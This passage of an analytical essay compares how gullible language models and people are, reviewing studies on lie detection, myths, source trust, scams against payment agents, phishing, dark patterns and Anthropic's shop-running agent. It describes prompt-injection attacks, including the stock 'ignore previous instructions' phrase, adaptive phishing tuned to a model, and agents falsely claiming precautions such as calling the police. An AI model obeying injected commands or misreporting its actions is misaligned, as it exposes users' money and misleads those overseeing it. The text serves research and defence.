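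*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026), a larger study, collected 39,200 judgments from four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models were right 54.6 per cent of the time and judged 58.3 per cent of the statements honest. Both figures look much like human results, but the second depends on the instructions. Each prompt contained the principles of one of seven theories of deception, and the 58.3 per cent is an average across all seven.

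One of the theories is that honest people offer details someone could check. With that theory in the prompt, the models judged 32.2 per cent of statements honest, compared with 88.1 per cent when the prompt described truth-default theory. Average accuracy varied only from 50.9 to 58.8 per cent across the seven theories. The theories mainly changed how the models answered when they couldn't tell whether a statement was honest, so a different choice of theories could have made the same models look much more or less trusting than people.

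### Recognizing popular myths

Models did better than people on well-known falsehoods. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) tested four models on 50 myths, such as the claim that people use only 10 per cent of their brains. With a neutral prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model each accepted 8 per cent of the myths, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 22 per cent and GPT-4o accepted 24 per cent.

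The human results used for comparison came from earlier research, in which two groups accepted 63 and 51 per cent of myths. Another study, of 829 people, had found a rate of 43 per cent. The size of the gap between people and models therefore depends on the human sample, but even GPT-4o accepted far fewer myths than any of these groups.

Some of the items are poor tests of gullibility. One "myth" is that psychiatric labels stigmatize people and cause harm, but a thoughtful reader might agree because she knows someone this happened to.

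A bigger problem, as with the vaccine myths, is that a model can reject a famous myth without assessing it. The statements come from a 2009 book that debunks all of them, and a model may have learned that the 10 per cent claim is a myth from the book or from the many pages that repeat its conclusions. If a new web page reports that people remember names better when they hear them in their left ear, a reader can't recall a verdict on the claim and has to judge it for herself. Someone who knows that all 50 statements are myths could still believe that page.

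The models' knowledge also protected them only partly when someone argued for a myth. They accepted the most myths when the user began with "I truly believe" and generally the fewest when the user claimed to be skeptical. Koopman and Zuccon then had models write one-sided defenses of the myths and added these to the context.

| Model | Myths accepted, neutral prompt | With a passage defending the myth |
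|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 41% |
| Llama 4 | 8% | 4% |

Llama 3.3 and Gemini now accepted about as many myths as the people in the main comparison. However, the prompt asked the models to answer "given the following information", so some may have accepted the passage only for the task. The people did not read these passages, so we can't tell how much a well-written defense would have persuaded them.

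Ordinary web pages had a smaller effect. When the researchers retrieved one passage for each myth from a general collection of web text, Llama 4's rate fell from 8 per cent to zero, while Gemini's rose from 8 to 10 per cent. The user's opinion made much less difference when there was a passage in the context.

*Beyond Belief* (2026) tries to separate recall from judgment more directly by having models rate the credibility of newly generated misleading stories, falsehoods that fact-checkers have already examined, and genuine information. It also distinguishes discernment from general skepticism. But as the paper points out, the new and old falsehoods differ in other ways, including how easy they are to verify, so a difference in ratings wouldn't show that novelty was the cause.

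### Deciding whom to trust

Readers often can't check a claim and have to rely on its source. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) compares how people and models do this, using an experiment by Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues. They had shown 10,195 people in 24 countries impressive-sounding but meaningless statements, such as "It is in refining that we are guided." Each statement was attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. On a seven-point credibility scale, people gave the scientist an average of 4.34 and the spiritual leader 3.69.

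Guan gave the same statements to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered both as itself and in the roles of 301 of the original participants, whose countries and religious views the prompts described. The spiritual leader got the higher rating in ten of the resulting twelve conditions, and the two speakers were level in the other two.

Guan then rewrote the statements in the language of physics, so that one ended "It is in quantizing that we are constrained." The new statements were just as meaningless, but the scientist now got a higher rating than the spiritual leader in ten of the twelve conditions. For example, GPT-5 answering as itself had rated the spiritual leader 0.92 points higher, and now rated the scientist 0.36 points higher. The gap changed mostly because the spiritual leader's rating fell, which it did in all twelve conditions. The scientist's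 rating never rose by more than 0.89 points.

Guan concludes that the models were judging whether the speaker's role matched the wording. On this reading, a spiritual leader is credible when he uses spiritual language and less credible when he talks like a physicist. People may know the same associations but also tend to defer to scientists in general. Guan suggests that models could have learned to match speakers with vocabulary because spiritual words in their training text usually come from spiritual speakers.

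A good match between speaker and wording is evidence that the speaker really said a statement, but not that the statement is true. The question "How credible do you find this statement?" could refer to either. The experiment also used only two statements of each kind, and no people rated the physics versions. People might have rated the spiritual leader lower on those too.

Neither pattern is clearly more gullible. A reader who noticed that the statements were meaningless would give both speakers the lowest rating. Llama 3.3 and Qwen3.5, answering as themselves, gave the scientist the lowest rating but rated the spiritual leader between 4 and 7. People rated the scientist above the midpoint of the scale.

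Models can use better evidence about a source when they have it. In another of Guan's experiments, the prompt contained the records of two villagers who had forecast the level of a river for 20 weeks. One had been right 18 times and the other 10 times. All six models gave a new forecast between 15.5 and 41.1 percentage points more credence when it came from the better forecaster. Five of them also trusted him more about the natural causes of events such as a summer fever, but hardly more about spiritual causes. This is sensible, because skill at forecasting river levels is little evidence of knowledge about spirits. No people took this test, but earlier studies had found that young children also prefer informants who have been right before.

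Other research has mixed results. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source labels bias people's judgments of faulty arguments more than models' judgments. People's average trust ratings rose from 2.71 for unlabeled comments to 3.69 for comments labeled as human. However, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that an impossibly precise statistic influenced six models as strongly as a valid one when they read it alongside three other sources. Earlier research suggests that people stop trusting precision once it is obviously impossible. The models criticized the impossible statistics when shown them alone and told to review them, but they criticized valid statistics too.

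### Why the results disagree

The studies seem to disagree about who is more gullible because they measure different things.

| Test | What the score measures | How a poor judge could get a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Lie detection | The share of messages judged honest | By suspecting more people, whether or not they are lying |
| Myths | The share of false statements accepted | By remembering the answers or rejecting everything |
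| Scientist or spiritual leader | The gap between two speakers' ratings | By ignoring the speaker and believing both |

One person could easily show all three of the models' patterns. A psychology professor might believe every hotel review she reads, reject all 50 myths, and consider a spiritual leader the better authority on spiritual language. We wouldn't say that she was more gullible than other people during one test and less gullible during another.

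A test of gullibility needs material that contains usable signs of falsehood. Hotel reviews may contain very few, which would explain why people do little better than chance on them. But the lie-detection studies include both honest and dishonest messages, so we can calculate discernment from their results. We can't do this for the myths, which were all meant to be false, or for the spiritual statements, which were neither true nor false.

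### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison needs the same instructions for people and models, but identical wording can affect them differently. In Markowitz and Hancock's study, the share of messages judged honest varied across wordings by about 5 percentage points for people and by more than 30 for the models. The models' share was at least 35 points higher than people's with the neutral question, but only 3 to 8 points higher when they were told that half the messages were lies. No single wording gives the true gap, so researchers should report results for several wordings.

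Guan's instructions treated people and models less equally. The models had to reply with only a number, and most had little or no opportunity to reason first, while a person can think before choosing a rating. A model answering in the role of a participant was also predicting what that person would say, which is different from deciding whom to trust. Such predictions can start out accurate and become inaccurate. In a separate experiment, models playing particular people began with about the same confidence in those people's religious beliefs as the people had. When a trusted expert called the reason behind a belief "a mystery", people's confidence fell by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, but the models' confidence barely changed.

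The stakes were low for everyone, since nobody had to stay in the hotels or follow the spiritual leader. This probably makes people look worse than they are. Someone who would read a review carefully before paying for a room may skim it in an experiment, whereas a model doesn't get bored. Researchers could pay people for correct answers, but describing a reward in a model's prompt only adds text to its context.

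The number and order of questions matter too. A person who judges many messages in a row may get tired or start to expect a certain mix of answers. Koopman and Zuccon gave the models one myth per prompt, so a model couldn't notice that every statement was false, though a person answering all 50 on a questionnaire might. A fairer test would give the model the whole questionnaire in one conversation or give each person only a few statements.

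Models may also have seen the test material in training. The hotel reviews have been public since 2011. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their models had probably trained on them, but think the effect was too small to matter. Until someone repeats the test with new reviews, we can't be sure that o3's 74.5 per cent accuracy reflects skill at spotting lies. Prior exposure is a less likely explanation for Guan's result, because a model that had read about the original experiment would have learned that people trust the scientist more.

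It is also unclear how many subjects a model counts as. Higley writes that Markowitz and Levine's 12 experiments had "over 19,000 AI participants", but all of them were runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash with different instructions. Each instance may be a separate believer, as the philosophical arguments suggest, but instances with the same weights are not independent samples. If the answers of any two runs of one model have a correlation of ρ, then n runs tell us about as much about language models in general as

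n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent subjects. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, 19,000 runs would be worth about 10 subjects. They would still give a very precise estimate of how Gemini 1.5 Flash behaves on that material, which is enough for someone deciding whether to use that model.

Repeated runs add even less when a model always gives the same answer. Guan's models answered as themselves in 301 trials for each set of statements, but these trials used only four different prompts, and two of the models gave the same rating to a prompt every time. It is safer to count the six models as six subjects. All six rated the spiritual leader higher on the original statements, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if each model were equally likely to favor either speaker. Even six may be too many, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

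## Models as targets of scams, and whether the comparison with human victims holds

The people and models that judged hotel reviews had nothing at stake. When a chatbot recommends a fake shop, the shopper still decides whether to pay. But an agent with access to someone's account can make the payment itself, so that person can lose money without hearing from the scammer.

### Recognizing a scam and resisting one

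Early tests only described an offer and asked the model for a decision. In *Can LLMs be Scammed?* (2024), Sehwag, Patel and colleagues based 37 scenarios on news reports of fraud. In one, a stranger offers two concert tickets online for $1,200. Excluding unusable answers, GPT-3.5 agreed to 22 per cent of the offers, GPT-4 to 9 per cent and Llama 2 to 3 per cent. All three models are long out of date. Every offer was a scam, so the rates don't show how well the models could tell scams from genuine offers.

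Real scammers keep trying after the first message. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a user's personal details and a simulated set of apps for payments, shopping and messaging. GPT-5.4 played the scammer, who might pose as someone the user trusted. It started with a small request, such as $50 for parking, and worked up to a larger one, such as a $3,000 deposit for surgery. The scam succeeded if the agent transferred money without authorization or gave away sensitive information.

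The table shows results for six of the eleven agents on the 160 tasks in Chinese. In a second round of tests, the scammer's messages also contained commands addressed to the agent, a form of prompt injection.

| Agent | Scams that succeeded | Opportunities to check a claim that the agent used | Scams that succeeded with commands added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 13.8% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 9.5% | 68.8% |
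| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 17.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 11.5% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 75.0% | 31.6% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 9.9% | 86.2% |

Ten of the agents also did the 160 tasks in English, where between 38.8 and 94.4 per cent of the scams succeeded.

The agents that lost least often were not the ones that checked most. DeepSeek V4 used more of its opportunities to check than any other untrained agent in the main test, yet three-quarters of the scams against it succeeded. GPT-5.4 rarely checked anything and usually kept the money. Some agents also claimed precautions they hadn't taken. Opus 4.6 made 195 such claims, about actions such as calling the police, and He and colleagues think these claims account for much of its apparent safety.

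Adding safety instructions reduced the attacks' success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1 to 0.6 per cent, or one task in 160. But all the tasks were attacks, so we can't tell whether the agent would still have helped a relative who really needed money for surgery.

*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested six agents on a mix of honest and fraudulent emails. The agents caught every phishing email taken from public collections, some of which are about 20 years old. The researchers then had one AI model write new phishing emails, while another repeatedly revised the writer's instructions based on how each agent responded. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did fairly well against the new emails, but the other four agents did much worse. Two of those four, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4, often failed to spot the new emails but complied with them less often, much as an employee may click a link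 and then not enter a password. As with famous myths, a perfect score on familiar examples is little evidence of how a model will handle new ones.

### False advertising and deceptive pages

A dishonest seller may want only to get an agent to choose his product over a better one. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market in which agents ordered meals or hired contractors for customers. Some businesses invented awards or customer reviews, or warned of food poisoning at their rivals. Others put commands for the customers' agents in their business descriptions.

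These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them. The commands often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the dishonest business. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the two small models.

Even agents that resisted lies shopped carelessly. Every model strongly favored the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time. In some conditions Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first offer, so a business could have made the sale by replying first, without lying.

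Web pages can also mislead through their layout. *Dark patterns* are designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend, such as a pop-up that makes refusing an extra charge harder than accepting it. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) describes 88 scenarios, each with one dark pattern. The most effective types were obstacles, which worked 52.2 per cent of the time, and social pressure or deception, which worked 47.9 per cent.

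The agents that were best at completing tasks were also among the easiest to steer. Weaker agents may sometimes have avoided a trap because they got stuck before reaching it. *DECEPTICON* (2025) also raises the possibility that better reasoning and planning make agents easier to manipulate. An agent that treats a pop-up as an obstacle to checkout may accept a charge because that is the quickest way to finish, without believing anything false about the charge.

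### An agent that ran a shop

In a 2025 test, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with real customers, mostly Anthropic employees, over Slack.

Employees talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee asked why it gave staff 25 per cent off if 99 per cent of its customers were staff, Claudius called this an excellent point and said it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests.

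Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase, newer models ran the shop with better tools, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required Claudius to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which made its prices higher and its promises more realistic.

Anthropic also appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, but this helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, and refunds tripled. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

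Claudius could still be fooled. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee claimed that everyone in their part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. After further confusion, it announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive.

Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system in their newsroom, and the reporters found ways to get free goods. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) puts the losses at over $1,000, but it is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence for the figure.

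These trials are informative because real customers used tricks that no researcher had planned. They don't show how well a human shopkeeper would have done. Many of the customers were trying to break the system for fun, and a person running a snack shop for friendly colleagues might give some things away too.

### Believing, obeying and pleasing

Claudius failed in different ways when it accepted the claim about the vote and when it gave discounts, though people might call both gullible. It apparently believed the false claim about the vote, but it may have had no false belief when it gave the discounts, since it had just agreed that they made no sense. Following a command hidden in a restaurant's description is a third kind of failure.

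| Failure | Example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Believing a false claim | Accepting an employee's word about how colleagues voted | Asking for evidence |
| Obeying an instruction in the text | Choosing a restaurant because its description tells agents to | Taking instructions only from the user |
| Giving way to please someone | Bringing back a discount after agreeing to end it | A pricing rule that customers can't change |

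The same action can result from different failures. An agent that pays a stranger's supposed hospital bill may believe the story, or it may doubt the story and pay because refusing seems unkind. A researcher could give the same conversation to a new instance of the model and ask only whether the story is likely to be true. If the new instance usually doubted it, reluctance to refuse would explain the payment better than belief would. This test would not be conclusive, because separate instances can judge the same text differently.

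SEA's results suggest that believing and obeying are separate weaknesses. When the scammer's messages also contained commands, the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 18.1 to 68.8 per cent, but against Opus 4.6 it fell from 35.0 to 15.6 per cent. Perhaps the commands made the scam easier for Opus to recognise.

Guarding against injected commands can also make a model easier to scam, because it may dismiss a real warning. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), the same model played both sides of a common scam, in which a seller offers free furniture, takes a delivery fee and never delivers. In one conversation, Meta's model Muse stopped while playing the seller and warned the buyer not to pay. The buyer, also Muse, reasoned that the warning was an injected command and ignored it. The seller then went back to the scam, and the buyer paid.

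Muse buyers reasoned about warnings in this way in 35 conversations. Developers train models to distrust text that tries to change their behavior partway through a task, but an honest warning also tries to change their behavior. To tell an honest warning from manipulation, a model has to consider who is writing and whether the advice is sound.

### The worker at the drive-through

Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan compare models with human employees in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (IEEE Spectrum, January 2026). They imagine a customer at a drive-through restaurant who orders a cheeseburger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. They write that no worker would comply, but that language models do comply with this kind of request.

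Schneier and Raghavan attribute the worker's resistance to three layers of defense: instincts about risk and other people's motives, experience of whom to trust, and a workplace that provides procedures and a manager to ask. People also have what they call an interruption reflex, which makes them stop and think again when something feels wrong. They argue that models lack this reflex, tend to answer when they should admit ignorance, and aim to please. They conclude that current models are "far more gullible than people".

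The example is persuasive about obedience, because the worker can't mistake a customer's order for the manager's instructions when the two arrive in different ways, whereas a model receives both as text. It is less useful for the other two failures, because the worker has no false story to assess and little reason to please someone demanding the cash.

Schneier and Raghavan also describe a man who phoned fast-food restaurants, claimed to be a police officer, and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. The managers had the instincts, training and experience that the essay credits to human workers, but the caller succeeded by first convincing them that he had authority over them.

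A fair comparison would therefore test models and people with the same tricks. The cash-drawer request is a crude attack that works on some models and hardly any people, while the fake police officer is a skilled attack that worked on people. The essay gives no success rates for either attack, so we can't tell from it whether models or people are more gullible when faced with the same deception.

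### Comparing models with scam victims

We can compare human scam victims with agents on what they know about the other party, how they respond to pressure, and what they can do when they have doubts.

People and language models both have to judge who is speaking, but a person usually has more evidence. She may recognize her brother's voice or know that he never calls her by her full name. Scammers try to remove this advantage by using text messages or imitating voices, so a victim who knows the scammer only from a chat is in nearly the same position as an agent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which two agents received an email saying that someone had taken over their owner's account and that they should stop listening to him. Both rejected it as a trick without seriously considering that it might be true. They also had little way to check, because they could verify identities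 only on the platforms that an attacker might have taken over, while a human assistant could have walked over to the owner's desk.

Models have far more information about how scams work than most people do, because their training data contains many descriptions and warnings. Reminding them of it can help. When Sehwag and colleagues put a character who had recently read about scams into the prompt, none of the three models agreed to more than 3 per cent of the offers. But models don't always use this information. In 133 of Squire's conversations, the model playing the seller recognized that it was running a scam, and the same model playing the buyer paid. The buyers' instructions explain much of this, because they specified what would make the buyers pay. People can also know the warning signs of fraud but miss them during an actual phone call.

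Urgency and emotion seem to affect models differently. A frightened person has trouble thinking clearly and feels she has no time to check, whereas a model receives urgency only as words and can spend as long on an urgent message as on any other. Schneier and Raghavan list false urgency among the simple tricks that fool models, but Sehwag and colleagues found that the models they tested often treated pressure to buy immediately as a warning sign. When an offer stressed scarcity, the models agreed to between 0 and 19 per cent of the scams, compared with 21 to 27 per cent when the seller seemed likable. Each figure comes from at most 37 scenarios, and Llama 2 often gave no usable answer, so this evidence is suggestive at best. It still counts against assuming that whatever frightens a person will also fool a model.

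When a woman sends her savings to a fake investment platform, the payment is good evidence that she believed in it, because she would bear the loss. An agent's payment is weaker evidence, because the money belongs to someone else and the agent has nothing obvious to lose. The agent is more like an employee who wires the company's money to a fraudster, though the employee may fear for her job. Some SEA tasks gave the agent its own allowance to protect. Calling the money the agent's own changes the text in its context, but it isn't clear that the agent cares about keeping it.

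People can stop and ask a friend, which is why scammers try to isolate them. Agents can check too, without the embarrassment that can keep a person from asking. In SEA, though, each of the eleven agents used less than a third of its opportunities to check a claim. The software around an agent can make a check compulsory, as Anthropic did with Claudius's prices. A check by another copy of the same model is less useful because both copies may miss the same scams. Two reviewers who each miss 10 per cent of scams will together miss only 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but 10 per cent if they always miss the same ones. Claudius and Seymour Cash were probably somewhere in between.

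Someone who has lost money to a scam usually remembers it, though people can fall for a second one, as thousands of complaints about recovery scams show. A new instance of a model remembers nothing of an earlier scam unless the software supplies a record, and it may not act on that record. Claudius could keep notes, yet it soon returned to the discounts it had promised to end. A company can instead use what it learns from a scam to train the model further. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on simulated attacks, which reduced the success rate of the scams in their main test from 84.3 to 38.8 per cent. Later instances benefit from this training even though they remember none of the attacks.

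### How useful the comparison is

The best argument for comparing agents with scam victims is that many of the same precautions help both. A company can use the comparison this way without settling whether its agent has beliefs. If it thinks of the agent as a new employee eager to please, it will limit how much the agent can spend, require a second approval for large payments, and confirm unusual requests through a separate channel. Project Vend supports part of this approach, because fixed procedures improved the shop's results more reliably than urging from its chief executive did.

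Squire's experiment offers some further support. Three of her four kinds of buyer, including one who was uneasy about paying in advance, paid in 87 to 92 per cent of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam. The fourth refused to send money to a stranger without some way of tracing him, and paid in only 21 per cent. A firm rule protected the model better than general unease, as it might protect a person. But a seller could invent the evidence the rule called for, a weakness that would also be familiar to human victims. When the model Kimi made up a phone number for this buyer, the buyer paid all 16 times. Squire, who works for the security company F-Secure, warns against treating her rates as comparable to those of real people.

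The comparison with human victims is misleading when people use it to predict which tricks will work. GPT-5.4 was far more vulnerable once crude commands were added, whereas we would expect a person who saw through a patient, well-informed con artist to dismiss them. We would also expect a person who can explain a scam in detail to avoid it.

The available rates don't support the claim that models are more gullible than people, either. SEA put every agent into a long conversation with a scammer, whereas most people who receive a scam message never answer it, and those who do may be unusually likely to pay. To compare the two fairly, a researcher would have to give people and agents the same messages and the same freedom to ignore them.

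A more basic objection is that a scam victim is one person, while an agent may be one of thousands of copies.

### Copies and retries

Suppose a trick works on an agent 2 per cent of the time. If a scammer tries it n times and the attempts are independent, the probability that it works at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ.

If attempts are independent, an agent that resists each scam 98 per cent of the time has a probability of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64 of failing at least once in 50 attempts.

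The same formula applied to the employees who received 20 phishing emails, but it assumes that the attempts are independent, which is less accurate for people than for models. Someone who gets a strange request for money every day will soon block the sender or warn her colleagues. A new instance of a model has no memory of earlier attempts, so it responds to the fiftieth as it would to the first, unless the system around it counts them.

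Independence can fail for models too. Imagine that a company uses one of two models, and the scammer doesn't know which. The trick works 4 per cent of the time on one and never on the other, so the average is still 2 per cent. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is now

0.5 × (1 − 0.96⁵⁰) ≈ 0.44.

If the company uses the second model, no number of attempts will help. An average success rate alone can't distinguish these cases, so researchers should also report how much results vary between repeated attempts on the same task.

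A scammer could also get a 64 per cent chance of at least one success by trying the trick once on each of 50 people. The greater difference is how widely he can reuse a trick that works. If 10,000 copies of a model all fall for the same 2 per cent of tricks, a trick that fools one copy will fool them all, whereas it would fail on most of 10,000 people who each fall for a different 2 per cent.

| | 10,000 people | 10,000 identical copies |
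|---|---|---|
| Victims of a trick chosen at random | About 200 | Usually none, but a 2% chance of all 10,000 |
| Average number of victims | 200 | 200 |
| Average after the scammer first tests 50 tricks privately | Still about 200 | About 6,400 |

On average, a scammer who doesn't test his tricks first will fool as many people as copies of a model. But he can run the model himself and try 50 tricks unnoticed. He has a 64 per cent chance of finding one that works, and it will then work on every copy. He learns much less from testing tricks on a few people, because in this example the next person has different weaknesses.

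Real cases are less extreme, because copies of a model work under different instructions and for different users, and their answers vary somewhat at random. People share weaknesses too, which is why scammers reuse scripts. But Tan and colleagues have shown that private testing can work on agents. On their scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most susceptible, Qwen3.7-Plus went from 0.12 to 0.95 after their system tailored the instructions for writing phishing emails to the model's responses. Of nine other agents that had played no part in this adaptation, four detected fewer than 10 per cent of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45 per cent, so a weakness may extend beyond copies of one model. After the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic also warned of cascading effects if agents built on similar models go wrong for similar reasons.

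Shared weaknesses are also easier to repair. The developer can run the same private tests before a scammer does, and a change to the weights or the standard instructions can reach every copy the company runs. People have to learn about a new scam individually.
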